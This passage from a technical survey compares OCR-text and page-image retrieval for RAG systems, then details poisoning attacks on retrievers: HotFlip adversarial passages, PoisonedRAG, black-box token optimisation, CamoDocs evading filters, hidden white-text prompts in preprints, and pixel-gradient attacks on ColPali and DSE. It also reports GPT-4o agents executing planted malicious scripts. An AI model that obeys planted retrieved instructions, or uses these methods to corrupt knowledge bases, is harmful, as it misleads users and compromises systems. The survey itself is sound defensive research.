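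On DocVQA, one of the ViDoRe datasets, ColQwen2's recall@5 was 66.7% and the text pipeline's was 40.6%. ColQwen2's developers had trained it on DocVQA examples, and Most and colleagues conclude that page-image retrieval does well on familiar material but generalises less well than text. The good score also suggests that Most and colleagues ran ColQwen2 correctly, which is in some doubt because the formula printed in their paper scores a page by a single best patch instead of by the MaxSim sum. The text scores on DocVQA need checking because Nougat and Llama 3.2 have the same results to four decimal places on all four measures. This is unlikely for two different OCR models and may be a copying error.

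Despite these doubts, the study is good evidence that a strong text pipeline can beat a 2024 image retriever on unfamiliar scans. It doesn't show the same for 2026 retrievers, which score far higher on clean pages. Xu (2026), in *Index Light, Reason Deep*, wrongly cites the study as showing that visual methods are about 12% more robust to poor document quality than OCR, although the text pipeline with Llama 3.2 was ahead at every level.

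### How much of the image advantage comes from poor transcription

Most and colleagues also criticised the original comparison between ColPali and text pipelines because it used Tesseract, an older open-source OCR program. If a text index is missing half the words on a page, a search may fail because of the OCR program rather than the search method.

*Retrieval or Representation?* tests this on VisR-Bench, a benchmark in which a system must find the page of a long illustrated document that contains the evidence for answering a question. The researchers ranked pages with BM25 throughout, kept the questions and scoring the same, and changed only the indexed text. That text came either from the benchmark's own Adobe extraction or from EasyOCR, Mistral OCR 3, or Ministral 3B, a small vision-language model instructed to write out the page as Markdown.

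They also adapted the text to each language. BM25 needs separate words, but Japanese is written without spaces, so a program has to find the word boundaries. Czech words change their endings according to grammar, so reducing them to a base form lets a query match more of them. A single step like these could change the share of questions with the right page in the top five by more than 10 percentage points.

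| Right page in the top five | BM25, original text | BM25, best text | Best image retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 languages | 73.9% | 82.8% | 84.4% |
| Arabic | 20.7% | 47.2% | 35.7% |
| Japanese | 39.4% | 85.5% | 90.0% |

Better text reduced BM25's average deficit from 10.5 points to 1.6, and in Arabic it put BM25 well ahead of every image retriever. Image retrievers avoid OCR, but they still have to recognise the script, and their training data probably included little Arabic. Either pipeline can therefore fail on an unfamiliar script, but builders of a text pipeline can keep the retriever and switch to an OCR model that handles the script.

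The researchers also tested pages whose evidence was mainly in figures. BM25 gained up to 31.1 points on these pages, partly from more accurate transcription of the words in the figures and partly from short descriptions of what the figures showed. Two neural text retrievers, SBERT and BGE-M3, also improved a great deal with better transcription, so poor transcription isn't only a problem for keyword search.

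These results somewhat overstate how well BM25 would do in practice. For each language, the researchers reported the score of whichever combination of OCR model and text processing did best on the test questions. Someone building a system would have to choose in advance and might choose less well. The scores for image retrievers come from the VisR-Bench paper, and the researchers didn't run those models again. The experiment shows that a model can look at each page once and write down most of what a search needs. But the best text often came from Ministral 3B, which is itself a vision-language model, so the experiment doesn't show that a text pipeline can do without a vision model.

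Many claims that images beat text rest on tests that mix the effect of the retriever with the effect of the OCR. If a study compares a 2025 image retriever with BM25 on poor OCR, an unknown part of the gap comes from the OCR. Poor transcription explains much of the lead that images have over keyword search on VisR-Bench. But images can keep an advantage in other tests, at least before a text reranker reorders the results. On ViDoRe v3, they came out ahead even when one model, Jina-v4, encoded both the image and text versions of each page.

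### When the characters are right and the meaning is lost

An OCR program can copy every character correctly and still leave out information a reader needs. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a contract with handwritten-style corrections. A delivery period of "ninety (90)" days was struck through and followed by "sixty (60)", and a daily penalty of $5,000 was struck through and followed by $2,000. OCR kept the words but dropped the lines through them, so the generator received a clause with two periods and two penalties. Its output attributed the confusion to drafting errors.

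To measure such failures, the researchers collected 570 documents (3,402 pages) from industrial workflows. Most were difficult to process, such as very wide project charts, very long receipts, watermarked pages, historical books, handwriting and tables that continue across pages. Annotators produced a checked transcription of each document, marking table structure and formatting. Ten OCR systems then processed the documents, and the same text pipeline searched each system's output with BGE-M3 and a reranker and answered questions with GPT-5.

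All ten systems did worse here than on OmniDocBench, a standard OCR benchmark. The best, PaddleOCR-VL, dropped from 92.9 to 78.2. Performance fell more on tables than on running text. HunyuanOCR still scored 86.1 for text, but its table score fell from 91.8 on OmniDocBench to 52.5.

The share of correct answers didn't follow OCR accuracy closely:

| Document type | OCR accuracy | Correct answers |
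|---|---|---|
| Watermarked pages | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Complex backgrounds | 77.4% | 88.7% |
| Tables across pages | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Historical books | 42.8% | 50.2% |
| Very wide pages | 28.1% | 49.1% |
| Meaning in the formatting | 82.9% | 52.8% |

On watermarked pages, a few wrong characters did little harm because the rest of the sentence usually made the meaning clear. But a missing underline or strikethrough can't be recovered from the remaining words.

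Sun and colleagues also measured retrieval and answering separately. With PaddleOCR-VL's text instead of the checked transcription, the retrieved passages contained less evidence and the final answers were less accurate.

| Document type | Drop in retrieved evidence | Drop in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Very wide or very long pages | About 22 points | 20 to 22 points |
| Several columns | 19.6 points | 32.0 points |
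| Tables across pages | 11.1 points | 22.0 points |
| Meaning in the formatting | 10.6 points | 41.2 points |

On very wide and very long pages, retrieval and answer quality fell by about the same amount, so most of the lost answers were probably retrieval errors. For documents with meaningful formatting, the retriever still found most of the evidence, but the answers became much worse. OCR had removed the formatting information before indexing, so the generator could hardly have done better with the text it received, even though the failure looks like a reading error.

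The researchers repeated the test with BM25 and another neural retriever, and the pattern across document types stayed the same. Splitting the text into passages by meaning instead of by its headings and tables only reduced the average loss from 16.7 to 16.2 points.

### Whether a generator reads images or text better

If transcription loses formatting, one remedy is to search the text but give the generator the page images. Sun and colleagues tried this with GPT-5, keeping the same text retriever and changing only what the model received.

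| Text used for the search | GPT-5 reads text | GPT-5 reads page images |
|---|---|---|
| OCR output | 73.54% | 52.92% |
| Checked transcription | 89.76% | 53.97% |

With the checked transcription, GPT-5 scored almost 36 points lower when answering from images than from text. The search was the same in both columns, so the gap comes from reading the pages. The experiment didn't test image retrievers, so it isn't evidence against them. Searching better text raised the image score in the second column by only one point, which also suggests that finding the page was not the main problem.

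Few companies have human-checked transcriptions of their archives, so the first row is the fairer comparison for a builder, and the gap there is still about 21 points. For documents with meaningful formatting, however, images raised accuracy from 40.32% to 51.58% because they gave GPT-5 some of the cues that OCR had dropped.

Several features of the test may have made page images seem less effective than they are. The collection includes extremely wide, long and high-resolution pages, which vision-language models often shrink, so a ten-point line on a very long receipt may become illegible. GPT-5 also had an easier task in the text version, where it received passages of at most 256 tokens, than in the image version, where it had to look through whole pages. The paper is inconsistent about its upper limit, since it reports an average accuracy of 89.76% with the checked transcription but elsewhere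 reports 100% for every document type.

Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, did slightly better with images than with text on the hard questions of ViDoRe v3. That benchmark's pages were more ordinary, and software produced their text. Which format works better seems to depend on the documents, the generator and the quality of the transcription, so GPT-5's result doesn't establish a general rule about images.

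### The same pages before and after damage

In *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both*, Bondarenko and Nikitin (2026) measured how page damage affects a text pipeline by comparing clean pages with damaged copies of them. They did this after their system performed badly in a competition where the task was to calculate a number from one passage in a PDF and name the block of text that contained the passage. With a 72-billion-parameter generator, the system had scored 82.5% on clean validation documents. The competition's test documents were low-resolution scans with a watermark across each page, and the team's first attempt answered 2.5% of the questions correctly.

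They suspected the transcription, so they damaged the validation documents to match the scans. They rendered each page as a grey JPEG at 72 dots per inch, added a diagonal "TESTING COPY" watermark and a header, and removed the text layer. They kept the questions, generator and settings the same. They then extracted the text twice, once with Tesseract and once with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model.

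| Correct answers | Tesseract | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Artificially damaged pages | 24.4% | 75.6% |
| Real test scans | 2.5% | 17.6% |

On the artificially damaged pages, the vision-language model recovered most of the loss, so Tesseract had missed words that were still legible. But the same model did badly on the real scans, which were dirtier and came from longer documents. It sometimes transcribed the watermark repeatedly until it reached its output limit. The winning team scored 85% on the same scans, so they were readable. Bondarenko and Nikitin conclude that their simulation underestimated the damage, and other tests that rely only on artificial blur or noise may do the same. The two rows also differ in their questions and in parts of the system, so the gap between them doesn't reflect scan quality alone.

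The experiment doesn't separate retrieval errors from reading errors, because the search and the generator both used the garbled text. Tesseract turned the block label "b06:" into strings such as "0%:", so the system named the correct block for none of the damaged documents, even when its answer was right. Measuring the share of common words such as "the" and "of" would have revealed the problem early. They made up 34.9% of the words in the median clean document, 23.7% after artificial damage and 15.3% in the real scans.

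Parsers can also learn to handle such pages. *WeVisDoc* (2026) adds damaged page images to a parser's training data, but only if their content is still legible and matches the correct transcription. Without this condition, the parser would learn to output text that isn't visible in the image.

Bondarenko and Nikitin didn't test any image retrievers. *RobustVisRAG* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fills some of this gap with 367,000 question-document pairs, covering material such as scientific papers, charts, forms, slides and handwritten notes. The documents have 12 kinds of artificial damage and 5 kinds of real damage, including blur, noise, low light, shadow, compression and damaged paper. In the paper's tests, the page-image system VisRAG and a text pipeline both did noticeably worse on damaged pages.

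According to Chen and colleagues, image systems fail on poor scans because the encoder mixes a page's content with its condition. Blur may make the embeddings of pages on different subjects too similar, and it moves a page's embedding away from the queries the page answers, which causes retrieval errors. The generator also has an image encoder, so it can misread a damaged page even after the search finds it.

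Cleaning up the images first didn't reliably help. A restored page may look better to a person without having a more useful embedding. Training only a small part of the model further on damaged pages limits how much accuracy it can recover, while training the whole model takes a lot of compute and can make it lose what it learned from clean pages.

The alternative in RobustVisRAG is to give the encoder one extra token that collects information about damage. This token can draw on all the patches, but the patches can't draw on it, so it doesn't feed damage back into the page's content. Training compares three pages at a time. Let *z*ₐ be the extra token's output for a blurred page, *z*ₚ its output for another blurred page, and *z*ₙ its output for a page in low light. The loss is:

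$$\mathcal{L}=\max\left(0,\;\|z_a-z_p\|^2-\|z_a-z_n\|^2+\delta\right)$$

The loss is zero once the low-light page's squared distance from the first blurred page exceeds the other blurred page's by at least the margin δ. If those squared distances are 0.5 and 0.4, and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.1, so training pushes the two types of damage farther apart. Another part of the training uses this information about damage to keep signs of it out of the patch embeddings.

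On pages with real damage, Chen and colleagues report gains of 7.35% in retrieval, 6.35% in generation and 12.40% for the two together, with about the same accuracy on clean pages. For the generation score, they gave the generators the pages that RobustVisRAG had retrieved, so differences in retrieval don't explain the improvement in reading. The results suggest that damage causes both retrieval and reading errors in image systems, and that fixing only the retriever wouldn't recover all the lost accuracy.

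### Small type and fine detail

Low resolution can hide information even on an undamaged page, as ColPali's steep drop in performance on dense French reports showed. Text pipelines can have the same problem, because many recent OCR models are also vision-language models and may have to shrink a large scan to fit into memory. Sun and colleagues list missed small print and failed numerical questions as typical results.

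Tests of reading alone show a similar weakness. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B text passages as page images and then blurred them, added noise or reduced their resolution. Removing 75% of the resolution cut the number of image tokens from 332 to 22, so each token had to represent far more text. The paper scored the model's answers out of 100 by their overlap with reference answers. Its method enlarges the parts of the page that the model's attention marks as important, which raised the score by 17.6 points under a two-pixel blur. The reported gains imply that without this method, the score fell from about 42 on clean pages to 27 with that blur and to about 24 with the strongest noise.

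A model that does best on clean pages may also lose the most on poor ones. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested how well models recognise typography, including fonts and colours. Gemini 3 Flash led on clean images with 66.7%, but its accuracy fell by 17.3 points under blur and 10.2 points under JPEG compression. Qwen3-VL-8B stayed between 46% and 53% in all conditions, including noise and rotation. The paper attributes Gemini's losses to its reliance on fine details of the letters, which blur and compression destroy first. Colour recognition held up much better, with accuracy above 90% even on badly damaged images.

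One model, GPT-5.2, improved from 53.5% to 61.8% with mild compression, so losing image quality doesn't always lower accuracy. These numbers don't apply directly to page search, because recognising a font is a different task from finding a page. But they matter for documents like Sun and colleagues' contract, where a generator has to recognise how the words look as well as what they are.

### Sideways tables and drawing numbers

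Adding OCR text to an index can make search results worse. Xu, of OpsMate AI, tested this on an 83-page catalogue of steel products that existed only as a scan and had many sideways tables. Xu first built an index from the table of contents alone, which linked each product category to its pages. With this index, BM25 put the right page in the top three results for 65.6% of 186 questions. The figure fell to 24.7% when Xu added the pages' OCR text, and was 23.1% with OCR text alone.

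The rotated tables are part of the explanation, because the OCR program turned them into meaningless strings. The contents page was a second cause. It names every product category, so once its text was in the index, it matched almost any question. It appeared in the top three results for 131 of the 186 questions, taking a place that the right page could have had. Correcting the rotation would not have fixed this, but excluding the contents page from the results might have.

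OCR text helped in one part of the catalogue, the section on special steels, where the scans were clear. The index from the table of contents found none of the 15 right pages there, while the version with OCR text found 13. Xu therefore recommends deciding page by page whether the OCR text is good enough to include, but hasn't tested a way to do it. The experiment used no image retriever, so it doesn't show whether retrieving page images would have worked better for the sideways tables.

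Xu did test ColPali on another collection, about 450 pages of engineering drawings for more than 20 bridges. The drawings came from design software and had an accurate text layer. Many look almost alike and differ mainly in the drawing number or bridge name.

| Search method | Right page in the top three |
|---|---|
| ColPali on page images | 20.1% |
| Embeddings of AI-written page descriptions | 30.7% |
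| BM25 on drawing titles | 49.4% |
| BM25 on titles, category labels and page text | 68.0% |

BM25 suits this task because it gives rare terms such as drawing numbers a high weight. Embeddings place similar content close together, which makes drawings whose numbers differ by one digit harder to tell apart. With MaxSim, most parts of a drawing number can also match the wrong drawing well, because all the drawing numbers share a prefix.

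Xu tested only one image retriever, ColPali, which has low resolution. That is too little to support the conclusion that the failure is structural rather than the result of a weak model. At ColPali's 448 pixels, ten-point type on a landscape A1 sheet, a common size for engineering drawings, would be less than three pixels tall, so ColPali may have been unable to read the drawing numbers. A newer retriever that accepts larger images could do better, and only testing one would show how much of the problem lies in the embeddings.

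The questions also favoured exact matching. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them from the page images, with instructions to include details such as drawing numbers or table names, and 82.9% of the questions did. Engineers may well search this way, but BM25 would be less useful to someone who only remembers what a drawing looked like.

Xu's results also help separate retrieval errors from reading errors. Given the right page image, Gemini answered 93.0% of the bridge questions and 83.3% of the steel questions correctly. When it relied on Xu's search system, the figures dropped to 65.6% and 30.6%, so most of the loss came from retrieval. Gemini had also written the questions and reference answers, which probably raised its scores, since it could repeat its own misreadings and still be marked correct. Even so, its scores with the right page were far higher than GPT-5's 54% in the test by Sun and colleagues,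 and they show that a vision-language model can read technical pages well when the search finds the right one.

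## How text knowledge bases are poisoned

An attacker can cause errors in a retrieval system by planting documents in its knowledge base. Researchers had shown this for text pipelines before ColPali and DSE appeared, so their results are the baseline for attacks on page images. The researchers mostly attacked dense retrievers, which compare text embeddings, and mostly used the same three collections. Natural Questions pairs real Google searches with 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, with 5.2 million passages. MS MARCO has Bing queries with 8.8 million passages from the web.

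### Choosing words with gradients

A white-box attack can use a gradient, which shows how to change each input number to raise a document's score. This works well for images, because a pixel can become slightly lighter or darker. Text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so if the attacker moved a token's embedding slightly along the gradient, the new numbers would almost certainly not match any token, and the attacker couldn't type the result into a document.

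*HotFlip* (2017) gets around this by using the gradient only to propose swaps. The original method changed single characters to fool a text classifier. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, adapted it to retrieval. For a token *t* in the planted passage *a*, they give every possible replacement *t*′ a score:

$$\text{score}(t')=e_{t'}\cdot\nabla_{e_t}\,\text{sim}(q,a)$$

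*e* is a token's embedding at the model's input, and the gradient ∇ shows how the similarity to the query *q* changes as the current token's embedding changes. Suppose the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and three candidates have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). Their scores are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.7, so the third looks best. But the gradient is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large change, so the attack computes the true similarity for the 100 highest-scoring candidates and keeps the best.

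Zhong and colleagues started with an ordinary passage, fixed its length at 50 tokens and repeated this step 5,000 times at random positions. The result is gibberish with a few relevant words, such as "bulls" and "russell" in a passage optimised for questions about basketball. To cover many queries, they grouped training queries with similar embeddings and built one passage per group. They measured success@20 on queries they had not used. The attack still needs a good sample of what people ask, and *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that it assumes access to a complete training set of queries.

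| Success@20 on Natural Questions | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, trained further on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| ColBERT, 50-token passages | 0.1% | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| ColBERT, 250-token passages | 0.1% | 8.5% | 20.1% |

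With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded for at least half of the queries on every single-vector retriever in the study. ColBERT is the closest text equivalent of ColPali because both use MaxSim. ColBERT was harder to attack, and longer passages worked better against it. Zhong and colleagues think this is because ColBERT's score combines many embeddings, so changing one token has less effect.

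Contriever is vulnerable largely because it ranks passages by dot product, which equals the cosine similarity multiplied by the lengths of the two embeddings. For a query embedding of length 1, a passage with a cosine of 0.5 and a length of 3 scores 1.5, which beats the 1.35 scored by a passage with a cosine of 0.9 and a length of 1.5. The optimised passages had unusually long embeddings. When the researchers capped the length at 1.75, the attack's success@20 fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the share of normal queries with a correct result in the top 20 fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. DSE uses cosine similarity, so an attacker can't raise a passage's score by lengthening its embedding.

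The planted passages worked on other collections but rarely on other retrievers. Fifty passages built from Natural Questions also reached Contriever's top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance. Against a retriever other than the one they were built for, the passages succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, even when the two retrievers were closely related.

BM25 resisted the attack completely. The queries in a group share few words except common ones like "what", which carry little weight, and the formula limits how much repeating a word can raise a passage's score. One passage optimised for BM25 was "what" repeated 50 times. BM25 may still be vulnerable to a passage written for one known question, because that passage can contain all of the question's rare words.

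### Repeating the question in the planted passage

A passage of gibberish can be retrieved, but it gives the generator no false answer to repeat. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits the planted text into two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to lead the generator to the attacker's answer. An attacker without access to the retriever uses the question itself as the first part. A language model writes the second part, a false passage of about 30 words that supports the attacker's answer.

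Putting the question's own words in the poisoned text works without any model access because a retriever has to place a question close to text that resembles it. The attacker doesn't need the retriever's weights, its search results or even its name, but does have to guess roughly how the user will phrase the question.

Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions per collection and planted five passages for each. The retriever, Contriever, returned the top five results. They counted a success when the generator gave the attacker's answer. The results on Natural Questions, with Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, show that an attack needs both parts:

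| Planted text | Planted passages retrieved | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| Gibberish optimised with gradients | 99% | 1% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% |
| Question and false passage | 96% | 97% |

The success rate was 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. When the researchers used HotFlip to optimise the first part against the retriever's weights, the rates were 97%, 94% and 90%, so white-box access brought no benefit here. The attack also worked with the other two retrievers tested and with a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. It succeeded less often, between 52% and 72% of the time, against an agent that could search several times before answering.

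These high rates depend on the number of planted passages. With five planted and five retrieved, the generator often received no genuine text. Success fell when the retriever returned more passages, because the additional ones were genuine. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same method changed 58% of LLaMA-2-7B's answers on Natural Questions with one planted passage, compared with 97% for the same model in Zou and colleagues' test with five. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, an attack designed to use only one planted text per question.

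### Newer retrievers and commercial embedding models

The retrievers in these early studies are small by current standards. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) repeated the HotFlip attack on six retrievers built from large language models and two older ones, Contriever and BGE-M3. They planted 10 or 50 documents of 50 tokens each in collections of millions and averaged the results over five runs.

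| Success@20 with 50 planted documents | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With 10 documents, the attack success rate against Contriever was still between 49.0% and 94.4%, but it was no higher than 22.7% against any other retriever. A study that tests only Contriever will therefore greatly overstate the danger of gradient attacks to most current retrievers. Larger models also tended to resist attacks better. On HotpotQA, the success rate fell from 25.1% against the smallest Qwen3 retriever to 11.0% against the largest.

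Li and colleagues looked for a property that predicts which models are vulnerable. On MS MARCO, the attack worked better on models whose document embeddings point in similar directions, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation is based on only seven models, and training a model to spread its embeddings out didn't consistently make it more robust.

They also planted the documents built for each retriever in the collections of all the others, and every success rate was below 1%. An attacker could do better by training a substitute model to imitate the target. The researchers didn't try this because it is expensive and a poor imitation would have made the targets look safer than they are.

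The results look much worse for defenders when the attacker picks one query in advance. In the attack by Chang and colleagues, the attacker plants a single document and has no access to the model's weights. The attacker can only send text to the embedding model and get its embedding back, as any paying customer can. The attack places a short string of tokens, usually ten, in front of the malicious text. It starts with random strings, measures how close each version of the document comes to the query, and makes the tokens in the best strings more likely in the next round. After 30 rounds, it keeps the best string. The attack needs no gradients, so it can target closed commercial models.

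The researchers tested 100 queries in each of 11 collections, using a small open embedding model. On seven of the collections, 5 to 10 tokens were enough to bring the planted document into the top five for nearly every query. MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, were harder, but the success rate usually passed 80% with about 15 tokens. Without these tokens, the malicious text never reached the top five.

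Attacks succeeded more often when the genuine documents matched the query less closely, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the query of about 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. A knowledge base with several good answers to a question is therefore harder to poison on that question.

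Chang and colleagues compared eight embedding models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba, but only on FiQA, a collection of financial questions. The attack succeeded close to 100% of the time on every model. It cost $0.21 per query with the OpenAI and Voyage models and at most $0.76 with Alibaba's. Strings built for one Qwen model also worked well on others in the family, but those built for the smallest Qwen3 model succeeded only 10% of the time on OpenAI's. Strings built for OpenAI's model had an average success rate of 74% across the models tested.

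These numbers are consistent with the low ones from Li and colleagues. Each HotFlip document in their test had to match a whole group of queries, including ones the attacker had never seen, whereas Chang and colleagues optimised each document for one exact query. A retriever that resists broad attacks can therefore still fail on a query that the attacker knows.

Repeating the question was less effective in Chang and colleagues' test than in *PoisonedRAG*, and on ArguAna it succeeded only about 20% of the time. The malicious text probably explains much of the difference. Chang and colleagues used a general instruction to the generator that was unrelated to the query's subject, so it pulled the document's embedding away from the query. The false passages in *PoisonedRAG* were on the right subject and often reached the top five results even without the question.

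Once the system had retrieved the instruction, most of the 11 language models tested followed it. Results varied more for systems that can use tools. When the planted text was an email with a malicious script, a single GPT-4o agent ran the script in 2% to 4% of trials. A team of GPT-4o agents ran a version adapted for teams in up to 80% of trials, possibly because the agent that executed the code never saw where it came from. The researchers didn't test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or use a reranker, either of which might block some of these documents.

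### Text filters and their limits

Many planted texts look odd, which suggests filtering them out before indexing or before the generator reads them. A common measure of oddness is perplexity, which shows how unexpected a language model finds a text. For a text of *N* tokens:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n\mid x_{<n})\right)$$

The model estimates the probability *p* of each token from the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. If half of the tokens instead have a probability of 1/2,000, the perplexity rises to 200.

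Average log probability per token, a measure closely related to perplexity, works well against gibberish. Zhong and colleagues found that scores from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, separated their optimised passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly. These measures are much less useful against *PoisonedRAG*, where the planted text is an ordinary question followed by fluent prose from GPT-4. Zou and colleagues report that a threshold strict enough to catch most of these passages would also reject a large share of genuine ones. Their exact numbers are doubtful, because they say they computed perplexity with cl100k_base, which only splits text into tokens and can't assign probabilities. The general result is still plausible, since the language in the passages is ordinary.

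An attacker can also lower the perplexity of a suspicious text. Chang and colleagues' optimised strings raised perplexity at first, but when they repeated the malicious text several times, the average fell below that of genuine documents, because repeated text is easy for a language model to predict. The document still reached the top results. A filter that also looked for repetition might catch this version, but the researchers didn't test one.

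Duplicate detection is a defence against attackers who plant several copies of the same text. Zou and colleagues computed a hash of each passage, a short code that is identical only for identical texts, and removed repeats. The attack's success rate didn't change, because a language model had written each false passage separately and no two were identical. Rewording the user's question before the search helped a little, lowering the success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. Against Chang and colleagues' attack, rewording lowered retrieval by less than ten points on most collections, and the drop disappeared when Chang and colleagues optimised the attack for several wordings at once.

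A more specific filter, tested by Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *CamoDocs*, removes any retrieved document containing a stretch of text that closely matches the user's query. Genuine documents rarely repeat a whole question, so the filter had little effect on normal answers. It kept the success rates of *PoisonedRAG*, CorruptRAG and another attack that includes the query below 12% on every collection and generator. Paraphrasing the question in the planted text didn't help these attacks when a language model checked for matches.

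Jung and colleagues then built CamoDocs, an attack that leaves the question out of the planted documents. It joins pieces of accurate text on the subject to pieces that support the false answer. It also swaps words in the accurate part to spread out the planted documents' embeddings, since some filters look for tight clusters. It chooses these swaps by using HotFlip's gradient method on a substitute retriever, so the attacker doesn't need the real one. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B gave the attacker's answer with ten planted documents per question.

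| | *PoisonedRAG*, question filter | CamoDocs, question filter | *PoisonedRAG*, average of seven defences | CamoDocs, average of seven defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 9.0% | 77.2% | 45.6% | 62.9% |
| Natural Questions | 7.3% | 40.4% | 46.0% | 35.4% |
| MS MARCO | 10.2% | 26.1% | 45.4% | 25.0% |

CamoDocs gets past the question filter on all three collections, but on average it beats the older attack only on HotpotQA. Its documents are harder to retrieve because they don't contain the question. Two other open generators showed the same pattern. On HotpotQA, CamoDocs averaged 61.8% against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5. These tests used Contriever for retrieval. With an older OpenAI embedding model and Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, the average fell from 60.8% to 41.0%.

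The strongest defence against CamoDocs was TrustRAG, which removes suspiciously similar documents and those that conflict with the generator's internal knowledge. It cut the attack's success on HotpotQA to between 23% and 29% with the open generators, but it can also remove evidence that users need. Jung and colleagues tested it without any attack on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events absent from any model's training data. TrustRAG discarded 91% of the retrieved documents, and correct answers fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. A company's internal documents are similar, because the generator's training data contains little about them.

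### Text that only a parser finds

Authors have already used a PDF's text layer to hide words from human readers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research preprints contained hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favourably. The text was white on a white background or in extremely small type, so a human reviewer would probably miss it. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot could unknowingly pass the instructions on.

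Those instructions were meant for someone who had already opened the paper, so they didn't need to be retrieved by a search. But a passage hidden the same way in a knowledge base could match a query and reach the generator, while an employee who checked the PDF would see only a normal report. The success rates above don't measure this route. Zou and colleagues, for example, added their passages directly to a text collection, so no parser could drop or garble them.

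Rendering a page as an image removes white-on-white text and most very small type. One-point type would be about half a pixel tall in ColPali and less than two pixels tall in DSE, too small to read in either. A text pipeline gets similar protection if it runs OCR on the rendered page instead of parsing the file.

This protection has gaps. Pale grey text still changes the pixels slightly, and a model might detect the difference even if a person doesn't. If a system searches page images but gives the generator text from the PDF's text layer, the generator still receives the hidden words. Rendering also doesn't protect against an attacker who changes the visible pixels, and gradients are easier to use on pixels than on words.

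## Changing pixels to raise a page's rank

Zhuang and colleagues describe their attack as the first on retrievers that search document screenshots. They released a preprint in January 2025 and presented the final version at the SIGIR conference that July. The attack changes the pixels of a page image until DSE or ColPali ranks the page highly for unrelated queries. The attacker has white-box access to the model but can't alter it, and the attack affects only the ranking.

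### Small steps on many pixels

HotFlip has to replace whole tokens, whereas pixels can follow the gradient directly. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255, and raising one of them from 200 to 201 produces another valid image. The attacker can therefore start from an ordinary page, called the seed, and shift all its colour values at once in the direction that helps:

$$x_{i+1}=\text{Clip}\left[x_i-\alpha\cdot\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_i,Q)\right)\right]$$

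Here *x*ᵢ is the page image after *i* steps, and *Q* is the set of target queries. The loss falls as the page becomes more similar to those queries. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient, so every pixel value moves by the same amount, α. Clip keeps the values between 0 and 255. If α is 1 and two values have gradients of 0.003 and −0.0001, the first value goes down by 1 and the second goes up by 1.

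This adapts the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015 as an attack on image classifiers. Zhuang and colleagues took 3,000 steps instead of the original method's one, starting with α at 1 and reducing it as they went.

Changing one colour value has very little effect, but the attack can change many at once. ColPali's input has 448 × 448 × 3 colour values, or about 600,000. If changing each value by one level raised the similarity by a millionth, and the effects simply added up, changing all of them would raise it by 0.6. In practice the effects don't simply add up, so the attack recalculates the gradient after every step. HotFlip, by comparison, changes one token at a time.

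Optimising one page took about 10 minutes for DSE and 20 minutes for ColPali on an H100 graphics processor. HotFlip used to take about four hours per passage on an L40, a less powerful processor. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* cut this to 15 minutes by comparing the passage with the average embedding of a batch of queries instead of with each query separately. Computing time is therefore no longer a major difference between the two attacks.

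### Three ways to alter a page

Many attacks on image classifiers limit how much each pixel can change, so that people don't notice. The formula above has no such limit, so over 3,000 steps a black pixel could turn white. Zhuang and colleagues controlled the visible damage in other ways and built three versions of the attack.

Direct optimisation changes the page itself. A setting called *p* limits the share of pixels that can change at each step, and the attack selects those with the largest gradients. On an image with a million pixels, a *p* of 1% allows ten thousand pixels to change per step. The attack makes a new selection at each step, so the total changed by the end may be much more than 1%. The changes look like concentrated noise, although the text stays more readable when *p* is low.

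In noise optimisation, the attacker builds a separate layer of noise and adds it to the untouched page. The same setting *p* limits the changes to this layer. The result looks blurry, and Zhuang and colleagues consider it the least noticeable version because users may assume the page hasn't finished loading.

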